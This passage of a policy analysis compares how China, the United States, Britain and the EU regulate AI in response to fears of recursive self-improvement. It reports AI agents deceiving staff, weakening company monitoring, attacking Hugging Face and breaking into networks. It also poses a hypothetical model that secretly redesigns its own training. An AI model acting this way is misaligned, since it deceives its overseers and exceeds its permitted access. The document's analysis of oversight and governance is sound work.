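How RSI entered official language is less clear. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, warned that July that RSI could lead to loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, named RSI in its Framework 3.0 in September 2026. Between those dates, Anthropic published the report that made the term popular on social media. The drafters could have taken the idea from Zheng, from Anthropic or from their own colleagues. There seems to be no public record of whether Zheng raised it with the Politburo.

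Many people could have added it to the framework. TC260 prepared the document with two bodies linked to the internet regulator (the CAC), as well as other research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Twenty-six organisations took part, according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, an article on the Korean news site OhmyNews.

Regulators have moved faster when the risk came from a product that people in China were already using. In early 2026 an autonomous AI agent called OpenClaw became a craze there, and the authorities issued security warnings within weeks. TC260 followed with a 90-page report on agents. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the report covers 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. By September, Framework 3.0 had an annex on managing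 agents that was more specific than anything essays about superintelligence have led to in China. It treats agents much as a company treats staff. Each agent gets an identity and the fewest permissions it needs, a person approves its riskier actions, and the operator cancels its credentials when it is retired.

### Western essays in the Chinese press

The AI Frontiers study is the best evidence on the first stage of the route. For a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, its author collected 61 mainland Chinese media sources that discussed four Western essays predicting superintelligence within a few years.

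| Essay | What it argues or describes | Chinese articles found | Estimated readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" (Leopold Aschenbrenner) | The US should keep its lead through an AI Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | States may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027" (Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues) | A US-China race to superintelligence | Over 20 | Over 1 million |
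| "The Adolescence of Technology" (Dario Amodei) | The main dangers of powerful AI and defences against them | Over 20 | Over 1 million |

Most of the coverage was serious, and 85 per cent of the sources summarised an essay without taking a position on it. The best summaries came from AI-focused WeChat accounts with millions of followers, such as AI Era and Synced. Readers also discussed the essays on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where threads about Amodei's had nearly 280,000 views.

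Rivalry between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43 per cent of the Chinese sources mentioned it, and only 18 per cent of those on Amodei's essay did. Wall Street News, a financial news site, translated nearly all of that essay but dropped the paragraph that names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities". AI Frontiers attributes the cuts to individual writers and editors rather than state instructions, because the original essays are freely accessible in China and some sources did discuss the rivalry. That seems plausible, although fear of punishment could lead editors to make such cuts without being told to.

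Aschenbrenner treats the approach of superintelligence as a reason for America to outrun China. Chinese readers of coverage that omits this rivalry learn that superintelligence may be near and hard to control, but not that some Americans hope to use it to dominate. Such coverage is more likely to spread a fear of losing control than a belief that superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage. Officials who read the originals would encounter both ideas.

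The study doesn't show whether the four essays influenced any official. It suggests that tech commentators may sway policymakers, but it bases this on Sheehan's general account, not on a case of an official changing a text after reading one of the essays. Because the study looked only for articles about the essays, it also doesn't show how many Chinese outlets ignored them. Page views and neutral summaries aren't evidence of agreement. State-affiliated bodies took little interest. The Paper, a state outlet, covered two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third.

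Two anecdotes from *Nathan Goes to China*, by the American podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, suggest different levels of Chinese interest in the American debate about AI safety. A Chinese professor who has published widely on AI safety told the host that his colleagues did not read "AI 2027" because it was "too political". The other anecdote is about a large Chinese technology company that has an AI agent survey the American debate and file a report on it every day. The host promised his sources anonymity, so nobody can check how typical either anecdote is. Companies have a commercial reason to follow the debate, since it contains a lot of information about what their American competitors can build.

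### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is an example of how a small group of advisers could turn a foreign idea into a Chinese institution. Britain invited China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the British and American governments announced the first national AI safety institutes. Several prominent Chinese scientists soon wanted China to have one too. Singer and colleagues trace how this led to CnAISDA, drawing on dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese media articles and Party documents.

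At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, the US-based scientist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute, and Chinese panellists spoke enthusiastically about it. A month later the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for five years, adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The leadership listed this goal alongside others on pandemics and cybersecurity but did not say which AI risks it meant. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. Supporters of an institute could still cite the decision, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai began competing to become the official institute.

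The association finally appeared in Paris in February 2025, at an event beside an international AI summit. Its founders include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, all of whom had already spoken about AI risk at home and abroad. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Because it is a network of existing bodies, the government did not have to choose among them. Its members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry.

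Fu wrote that the association had government support, but it was unclear which part of the government provided it. Singer and colleagues suggest it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. In mid-2025 the association appeared to have no staff, researchers or budget of its own, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time employees. The association did not test models and could not require companies to do anything. A document presented at its launch called for early warning of AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", but did not assign anyone in China to provide it.

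The association's main purpose was to represent China abroad. Its website was only in English, and its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. This design fits well with Singer and colleagues' conclusion that the founders sincerely worry about catastrophe, while the government probably backed them mostly to gain a place in international discussions.

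They also suggest that the group may have influenced Xi, because he called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response at the Politburo's study session two months after the launch. The evidence is thin, and Zheng, the expert who briefed the session, is not one of the founders they profile.

Singer and colleagues proposed the World AI Conference of July 2025 as an early test of the association's influence at home. The results were mixed. Geoffrey Hinton met Chinese officials privately to discuss AI safety, and Zheng gave his warning about RSI, but the action plan the government published there did not mention self-improving AI. Since then, other bodies have done the testing and written the standards. CAICT added self-awareness, deception and loss of control to its safety tests in February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, and TC260 has set up a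 working group on AI safety. It is hard to say how much the association contributed to this work, because several of its members were doing similar work before it existed.

### What China requires and pays for

Chinese regulators are strictest about content. Before a company can launch a model to the public, provincial officials must review it and the company must then file it with the CAC. Some companies are in contact with the agency weekly or even daily. Every month, providers must also update the test questions that the *anquan* standards require. The rules visibly affect the models' answers. When the China Media Project asked three Chinese models in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, those from Z.ai and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's work instead.

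The CAC has also shown that it can slow the whole industry. For about six months in 2023, Chinese companies with models comparable to ChatGPT could not launch them while officials wrote the standards, according to The Cognitive Revolution. The delay was a real sacrifice for a country trying to catch up. But the resulting rules were mainly meant to prevent politically sensitive answers, and the final version was milder than the draft because the government also wanted economic growth. The episode is good evidence that Beijing is willing to delay AI over a danger it takes seriously, and that its main concern in 2023 was political.

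New rules on human-like AI services came into force in July 2026. They apply to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, such as AI companions, and forbid companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives. Users under 14 need a parent's consent. The CAC and four other agencies narrowed the rules after publishing a draft. The draft had required a person to take over a conversation in an emergency, for example if a user was considering suicide. The final text requires only "necessary intervention measures" and a call to a guardian or emergency contact. As in 2023, officials dropped a requirement that would have been expensive for companies to meet at scale.

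| Measure | Applies to | Binding? | Bearing on RSI or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing of models | Services offered to the public | Yes | Little; mostly content |
| Rules on human-like AI, July 2026 | Emotional companion services | Yes | None; dependence and child protection |
| Cyber incident reports, November 2025 | Network operators | Yes | Only if the event is a cyber incident |
| Ethics reviews, April 2026 | Research projects, before they start | Yes | Possible, depending on the reviewers |
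| AI Plus, August 2025 | Officials and industries | Targets for adoption | None |
| CAICT's safety tests, February 2026 | Models that CAICT tests | No | Includes loss of control |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Developers, operators and users | No | Names RSI; includes advice on developing models |

AI Plus gives officials numerical targets for adoption, but there seems to be no comparable target for safety. Public funding for safety research is harder to trace. Chinese researchers published a couple of papers a month on frontier AI safety in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, according to a Concordia AI database cited by The Cognitive Revolution. Most of this work is done in universities, which depend heavily on the state, so the government presumably pays for some of it, though this doesn't show that anyone in government decided to fund research on loss of control.

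### An accident inside a laboratory

Chinese regulation generally applies to AI services rather than the models behind them, which leaves a serious gap where recursive self-improvement would begin. For example, a model at a Chinese company might redesign its own training and hide the change from the engineers. If the company had not yet offered the model to the public, it would not have had to file it, and the rules on AI companions would not apply either.

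The cybersecurity rules might apply. Since November 2025, ordinary network operators have had to report cybersecurity incidents to provincial officials within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report (Mondaq, *Cybersecurity Law Revision Progresses With Expected Hike In Penalties*, 2025). The developer would probably have to report an attack if its model broke into another company's servers, but it may not count as an incident if the model only deceived the developer's own engineers.

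Ethics review comes closest to a binding check on RSI. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions ordered universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees to review AI projects before they begin. The draft had required this only "where conditions permit", but the final version removed that exception. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. A careful committee could question a plan for self-training AI. However, a company can appoint its own committee, and CAICT and another institute are still working on the standards for assessing risk.

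Framework 3.0 includes voluntary guidelines for developing models. TC260 also calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) in its statement of principles. According to OhmyNews, the framework leads to national standards, then to rules for each industry, and finally to company practice. If that happens, the preface's concern about self-improvement could eventually affect what laboratories do.

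So far, Chinese policy texts have tended to cover frontier risks less the closer they are to enforcement. China's first national standards on AI security, finished in 2025, deal with current harms, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. Even voluntary testing showed the same pattern. CAICT's earlier benchmark had categories such as "Appeal for power", but the results published in May 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, according to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* in Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, ChinAI. TC260's planned standards for agents may be an exception. Its report on agents proposes limits on their autonomy and ways for people to intervene, though it is mostly about data leaks and similar faults.

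China is not about to pass a general AI law that would fill the gap. A 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI but added no binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. In April 2026, scholars at Nanjing University became the third group to publish a model AI law. Their draft would prohibit uses such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and treat AI in courts, hospitals and critical infrastructure as high-risk. The same month, two articles in state media argued that a comprehensive law would be too rigid or that conditions were "not ripe". A draft cybercrime law would require providers to watch for the mass production of malicious code, but this addresses criminal use of AI rather than AI escaping control. More expert drafts and new export controls on AI appeared in October, judging by headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety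 in China*. Export controls determine who abroad may obtain a Chinese model, but would not stop a laboratory from letting the model improve itself.

A state-affiliated think tank has given the most direct explanation for this lack of urgency. In a report summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, it accepted that AGI could lead to loss of control but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the risk was unlikely to arise soon. Many sceptical Western researchers hold the same views. The think tank's reason for doing little now could disappear quickly if Chinese models began to improve themselves.

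Another reason is that responsibility for AI policy is divided. According to the Asia Society, the CAC, the ministries of industry, science, foreign affairs, public security and state security, the economic planners and the army all have some part in it. With so many bodies involved, a risk that doesn't clearly belong to one of them can easily end up with none of them responsible for it.

Foreign visitors disagree about how far official attention has shifted. A guest on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in May 2026 that the government had raised AI safety for discussion, but that its leaders "haven't made up their mind". That summer, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that regulators still focused on content and laboratories treated safety as compliance. It predicted that proposals about loss of control would gain little support. Framework 3.0, published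 soon afterwards, suggests that this prediction underestimated the support regulators would express in their statements, though not yet in their rules.

### Mythos

In 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model that can find security flaws in software automatically. Mint reports that the release alarmed officials in Beijing, who pushed Chinese companies to match the model. In August Z.ai said it had done so.

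Officials evidently took the model's abilities seriously, so disbelief in powerful AI is a poor explanation for this reaction. But those abilities were in hacking, which governments already understood and feared. An official who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could still have worried about an American company that could find security flaws in Chinese banks and power grids.

A desire to catch up best explains Beijing's reaction, since it demanded an equivalent after the leading American company released a model. Distrust of the United States probably added to the urgency, because a tool that finds flaws can help repair them as well as exploit them, and China could not count on an American company to share it. If officials had mainly feared losing control of AI, they would have had some reason to hesitate before asking several companies to build the same thing. Nothing in Mint's report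 suggests that they hesitated.

The report does not identify the officials or explain how they applied the pressure, so it is unclear whether companies received money, orders or only encouragement. Beijing's first response to a dangerous foreign model was to want its own. Some caution followed once a Chinese equivalent existed, when Z.ai planned its two-week delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3.

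### "Fearmongering"

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. Two days later a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about it. The spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

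Mint describes this as a response to American calls to slow down, which makes it sound as if Beijing had dismissed the danger. But Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and had urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. He also said that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation. Mint attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to the ministry, but The Korea Times traces it to a Global Times editorial, which complained that the essay was full of provisions for containing China.

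Disbelief in AI risk is again a poor explanation. On the day Guo spoke, TC260 published a framework that warned about self-improving AI. According to ETV Bharat, Guo cited the framework the next day and said that China took the technology's inherent risks seriously. However, diplomatic statements before a summit are weak evidence of belief.

China's wish to catch up and its distrust of the United States both fit Guo's reply well. A slowdown that left the chip restrictions in place would preserve America's lead, and any country that was behind would object to that. Beijing also had reason to doubt that Washington would slow down. The day before Guo's reply, Donald Trump had played down the calls for restraint and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". For these reasons, even a Chinese official who was terrified of superintelligence could have rejected Amodei's offer.

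An American proposal for a slowdown without chip controls would help to separate the two motives. If Beijing rejected that too, distrust of containment would be a weaker explanation. The closest thing to such a test so far is the panel on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted in April, in which Xue and Zeng took part. A prominent Chinese commentary, carried by several sites, stressed Sanders's fears of extinction and his idea of a treaty like those on nuclear weapons. But this was a media reaction, and commentators can welcome a treaty without having to give anything up.

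The Chinese response to Amodei also points towards distrust. His January essay was about as hostile to the Party as his September one, but Chinese media covered it sympathetically and usually left out the rivalry with China. In September, the ministry and the Global Times responded to the part about China. The dispute over chips has also entered the Chinese definition of AI risk. According to OhmyNews, Framework 3.0 lists supply cuts caused by other countries' export controls among AI's inherent safety risks, so Chinese regulators could see Amodei's proposal as reducing one risk by increasing another.

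## Do governments whose researchers believe act differently? The United States, Britain and the European Union

The United States has the most outspoken believers in recursive self-improvement (RSI), but its federal government relies on voluntary promises from AI companies. The European Union has binding rules for the most capable models, although the little evidence available suggests that its researchers are more sceptical. How common the belief is among a country's researchers therefore doesn't predict how strictly its government regulates. In the United States, however, the belief appears in draft laws, a state's security planning and the argument over selling chips to China.

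### The alarm of September 2026

No survey has measured how many American researchers believe in RSI. The belief is clearly common at the leading companies, judging by the 2025 interviews and the more than 1,100 employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing automated AI development. American academics seem more divided.

The belief became national news through Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. He had resigned from Anthropic, and *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as writing that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Other researchers had left with similar warnings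 since 2023 and attracted much less attention. The economics newsletter Noahpinion offers some guesses about why Coxon attracted more, including that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and that AI had solved a famous mathematical problem. If either guess is right, events made the public receptive to a belief that researchers had held for years.

Four days after Coxon's warning, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Amodei called this the beginning of RSI and wrote that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". The second was the Hugging Face attack, which alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of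 agents with equally misaligned goals could take over the entire internet.

Amodei also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thought even an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger.

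He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with an employee's access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that, while Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay without a similar commitment. Within a week, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots had sued, claiming that a coordinated slowdown broke antitrust law. American companies that want to slow down together may therefore need the government's permission.

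OpenAI went further on 25 September, when it paused training of its most capable models, and three days later decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Noahpinion argues that the companies must be sincere, because a slowdown would let smaller competitors catch up. This is a good argument about the pause, which had a downside for OpenAI, but a weaker one about endorsing an essay. OpenAI's agents had also just broken into or probed government websites in two countries, so it had reasons to pause that were unrelated to superintelligence. Shortly after the pause, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing in order to keep releases on schedule.

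### What Washington and the states did

Donald Trump called the warnings a "hoax". On 19 September he promised an "AI Force" and said his administration would not hinder the industry's growth. Ten days later he and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to have internal controls, oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The accord is voluntary, and Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing of new models before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate.

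The accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay, so the alarm probably influenced it. But the White House chose the response that required the least of the companies. External auditors can do little about RSI unless they can examine what a laboratory does with its unreleased models.

Federal agencies took the problem more seriously than the president's language suggests. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices for training and testing advanced AI agents, which three agencies published on 16 October. The agencies advised developers to restrict the agents' access to tools and networks and to keep monitoring systems out of the agents' reach. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring during internal coding work. As in Beijing, technical officials were writing about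 AI that resists oversight while the country's leader talked mostly about other things.

Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities. Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents and their safeguards as part of a consumer protection investigation. The commission could have opened that investigation even if nobody there knew about recursive self-improvement.

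The states have acted more firmly. California passed a frontier AI transparency law in 2025, and in September 2026 it set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors. Florida asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. In Virginia, Governor Spanberger's Executive Directive 6 mentions RSI by name, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026). The directive calls for a statewide plan against AI-related cyber threats, briefings at least every quarter and a practice exercise at least once a year. These are sensible steps for a state to prepare for what self-improving AI might do to its computer networks, but they don't stop laboratories from building it.

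### Bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made the most drastic proposal, a September 2026 bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). They also want to pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. The pause would cover any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and forbid companies even to modify one, so it would stop the work that RSI requires. Some violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill also calls for international agreements to keep others from building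 superintelligence.

Several employees of AI companies support the bill. One, a Google DeepMind engineer, said the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. This is a clear case of belief leading to a policy proposal, but both versions of the bill are still in committee.

Anthropic's draft bill, which it circulated in October, was much milder. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. A court could block a model at the department's request, but only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The danger would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the developer losing control of the model, and threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage. Lau and colleagues report that the bill would also have overridden California's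 transparency law. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the bill could make dangerous models harder to block than under current law, and Anthropic then promised to revise the wording and reconsider the thresholds.

The requirement that a risk be "imminent" would be a serious obstacle for dealing with RSI. A company might let its model redesign the next one for months without creating a danger anyone could call imminent, and once the danger was obvious, a court order might come too late.

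On 30 November, Amodei (2026) addressed the problem more directly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legal "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Evaluators could use that time to look for faults that the model might pass on to its successor. Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days, as Michael Parekh notes in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, though the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. That delay is better evidence of what the company believes than the essay is, because Anthropic had only just sold shares to the public and new shareholders rarely welcome product delays.

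Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful to control. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects to Anthropic's whole strategy, arguing that a company that races to superintelligence to set a good example also leads others to race. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, drew a similar complaint in late November after warning that people could lose control of self-improving AI. Common Dreams reports that Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down.

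The midterm elections have improved the prospects for some of these proposals. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to make companies disclose their use of RSI and submit to audits of it. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also approved over 40 local measures restricting data centres. However, the poll question combined AI with data centres, and people can oppose data centres because of their electricity bills without expecting superintelligence.

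### Slowing down while holding China back

Belief in RSI has also provided an argument for keeping advanced chips out of China. In January 2026 Amodei called the next several years a "critical period", in which someone would very likely build what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He wrote that he saw "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry" during that period (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). If AI is about to start building its own successors, chips sold to a rival this year could matter far more than chips sold in ten years, whereas a country that expects AI to improve at an ordinary pace can sell them now and deal with the consequences later.

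In September he made chip restrictions part of his plan for slowing down. If only American companies slow down, Chinese companies catch up and the Americans feel they have to speed up again. A larger lead would give democracies more room to be careful, so he wanted to "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He backed restrictions on chips and the machines that make them, and stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

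Some arithmetic shows why he connects the two. If a company finished two frontier models a year and had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each in its research, the waits would add up to roughly four to six months a year. American companies are only several months ahead of Chinese ones. The actual delay would be shorter, because older models could continue the research in the meantime, but a government that fears losing its lead would still notice it.

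The usual reply is that this plan makes Chinese cooperation less likely, which Amodei needs for its last part. He asks Beijing to agree to limits on AI while Washington deliberately keeps China behind. The official Chinese reaction to the September essay was mostly about that part. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the US-China race to AGI a "powerful, yet misleading narrative". If the race is largely imaginary, controls meant to win it could help start a real one, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have argued about racing in general. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, adds that China is also worried about existential risk and that it is too early to give up on an international policy.

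This reply is a strong account of how Beijing sees the offer, but a less convincing reason to drop the controls, because nobody knows whether China would agree to slow down in return. Amodei may well believe his own argument, but he is not a neutral adviser, because the controls would also hold back Chinese developers that sell cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's products.

American chip policy has not followed the believers' advice. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Congress began a serious push for tighter controls in November, after Huang admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for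 Chinese intelligence. One of the bills under discussion would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Amodei had given Congress an argument for such a ban well before the scandal prompted the push.

### Britain

Britain has many of the Western AI safety community's researchers and organisations. Field, Douglas and Krueger reported from their interviews that British AI researchers at large are sceptical about an intelligence explosion, but their evidence is very thin. Both could be true, and a small group with access to ministers can influence policy more than a sceptical majority without it.

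The British government founded its AI safety institute in 2023, largely because of arguments about the dangers of frontier models. It gave the institute far more money and staff than China's equivalent had, so it acted on its concerns as well as voicing them. But Parliament has passed no frontier AI law, so the institute needs companies' permission to test their models.

British lawmaking has dealt with more familiar harms. In September 2026 the government announced legislation requiring apps used by children to block nude images (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, is consulting until 14 January 2027 on whether to treat AI as a product, so that people harmed by a defect could claim compensation more easily (Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*, 2026).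 A right to compensation offers little protection against the risk of human extinction.

Britain was not among the first signatories of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, the statement that Finland and Norway launched in September. On 9 November, however, it signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) with eight other governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and name loss of control among the risks it should cover. Developers also promise to be able to shut a model down "including during training and internal use". The declaration is one of the few government-backed texts that deal with AI inside the laboratory, where RSI would begin, but it is not legally binding.

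### The European Union

The EU has the strictest law of the three. The preamble to its AI Act lists dangers of general-purpose AI, including unintended problems of control and models that copy themselves or train other models. The law requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which requires them to examine risks including loss of control. The Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so it is less clear how far it covers a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research.

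These rules do not seem to result from widespread belief in RSI among European researchers. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021 as a product safety law, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later. Yoshua Bengio, who works in Canada, was one of the experts who led the drafting of the code. As in China, a few advisers could get the idea of losing control of AI into an official text, whatever most local researchers thought of it.

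European leaders now say much the same as the believers about controlling AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, both signed the September call. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories, who wanted compulsory testing before release and asked UN members to consider an international institution that could verify compliance. They mentioned warnings that AI might develop faster than people can manage, but did not ask anyone to slow down. Britain, France, the United States and China were not on the list, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*.

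Some Europeans reject the call's description of the problem. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said people are losing control of the companies that make AI, not of the technology. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports his view that a global treaty would take years, while governments could already enforce existing laws and threaten executives with prison. He wants tougher action than most believers in RSI do, but not because of superintelligence.

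### What the comparison can show

| Government | Belief in RSI among researchers | What officials say | What it has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Common at frontier companies, disputed elsewhere | Trump: a "hoax"; agencies warn of agents that evade oversight | Voluntary accord and practices; consumer protection inquiry |
| California | The same | Called on Washington to act too | Transparency law; certification of evaluators |
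| Britain | Strong safety community; wider scepticism reported | Signed a declaration that names loss of control | Well-funded safety institute; no frontier law |
| European Union | Scepticism reported, on very little evidence | AI must stay under human control | Binding AI Act; code that names loss of control |
| China | Senior scientists warn of catastrophe; wider scepticism reported | Xi: "always under human control"; TC260 names RSI | Binding rules on content and services; voluntary framework on frontier risks |

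Who holds office evidently matters a great deal to AI policy. California and the American federal government listen to the same researchers and companies, yet California has passed laws on frontier AI while the White House prefers voluntary measures. If policy simply followed researchers' beliefs, the federal government would have the strictest rules in the table.

However, four governments are far too few to show that belief has no effect. The information about belief is also the weakest in the table, and for Europe and China it comes largely from a few remarks in the 2025 interviews. The four cases are not independent either, because Europe's rules apply largely to American companies, and governments read the same warnings and sign one another's declarations.

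Incidents explain the timing of policies better than the differences between them. The leaders who signed the September call cited AI systems that had bypassed safeguards and entered real networks, and Trump signed his accord the same month. But governments everywhere learned of those incidents at about the same time and still chose different measures.

Industry lobbying could account for some of the contrast, since the United States has most of the leading laboratories and so the most to lose from strict rules. But companies don't always lobby in the same direction. Anthropic asked for a federal law and, in the same draft, tried to weaken California's. Huang's campaign for chip sales succeeded against the advice of people who feared a Chinese superintelligence, which suggests that direct commercial interests can outweigh beliefs about the future.

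Legal tradition probably matters too. The EU often sets requirements for products before companies may sell them, and did the same for AI. American authorities more often sue afterwards, which fits the trade commission's inquiry and the lawsuits that several states have brought against OpenAI. These approaches are much older than the debate about RSI and would have led to different laws even if researchers everywhere had agreed.

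The next Congress will be a better test of whether researchers' beliefs affect policy than another comparison between countries, because it will have a new majority but mostly the same researchers to listen to. If it passes Trahan's rules on disclosing RSI, the election will be a more likely cause than any change in scientific opinion. Trump could still veto the rules.

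## What US-China talks reveal

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other about serious incidents. Their published accounts of the talks do not seem to mention recursive self-improvement (RSI). Officials most readily named dangers they already understood, such as cyberattacks and weapons. The two governments need to agree on little about superintelligence to run a warning system, but they would need to agree on much more to slow down AI development.

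### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Each government was apparently most willing to raise harms it blamed on the other.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not need to agree about the future of AI, since even a crude program could cause a catastrophe if it controlled nuclear missiles. The promise was also easy to make, because neither government had announced any wish to let a machine make that decision.

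### Two accounts of the September summit

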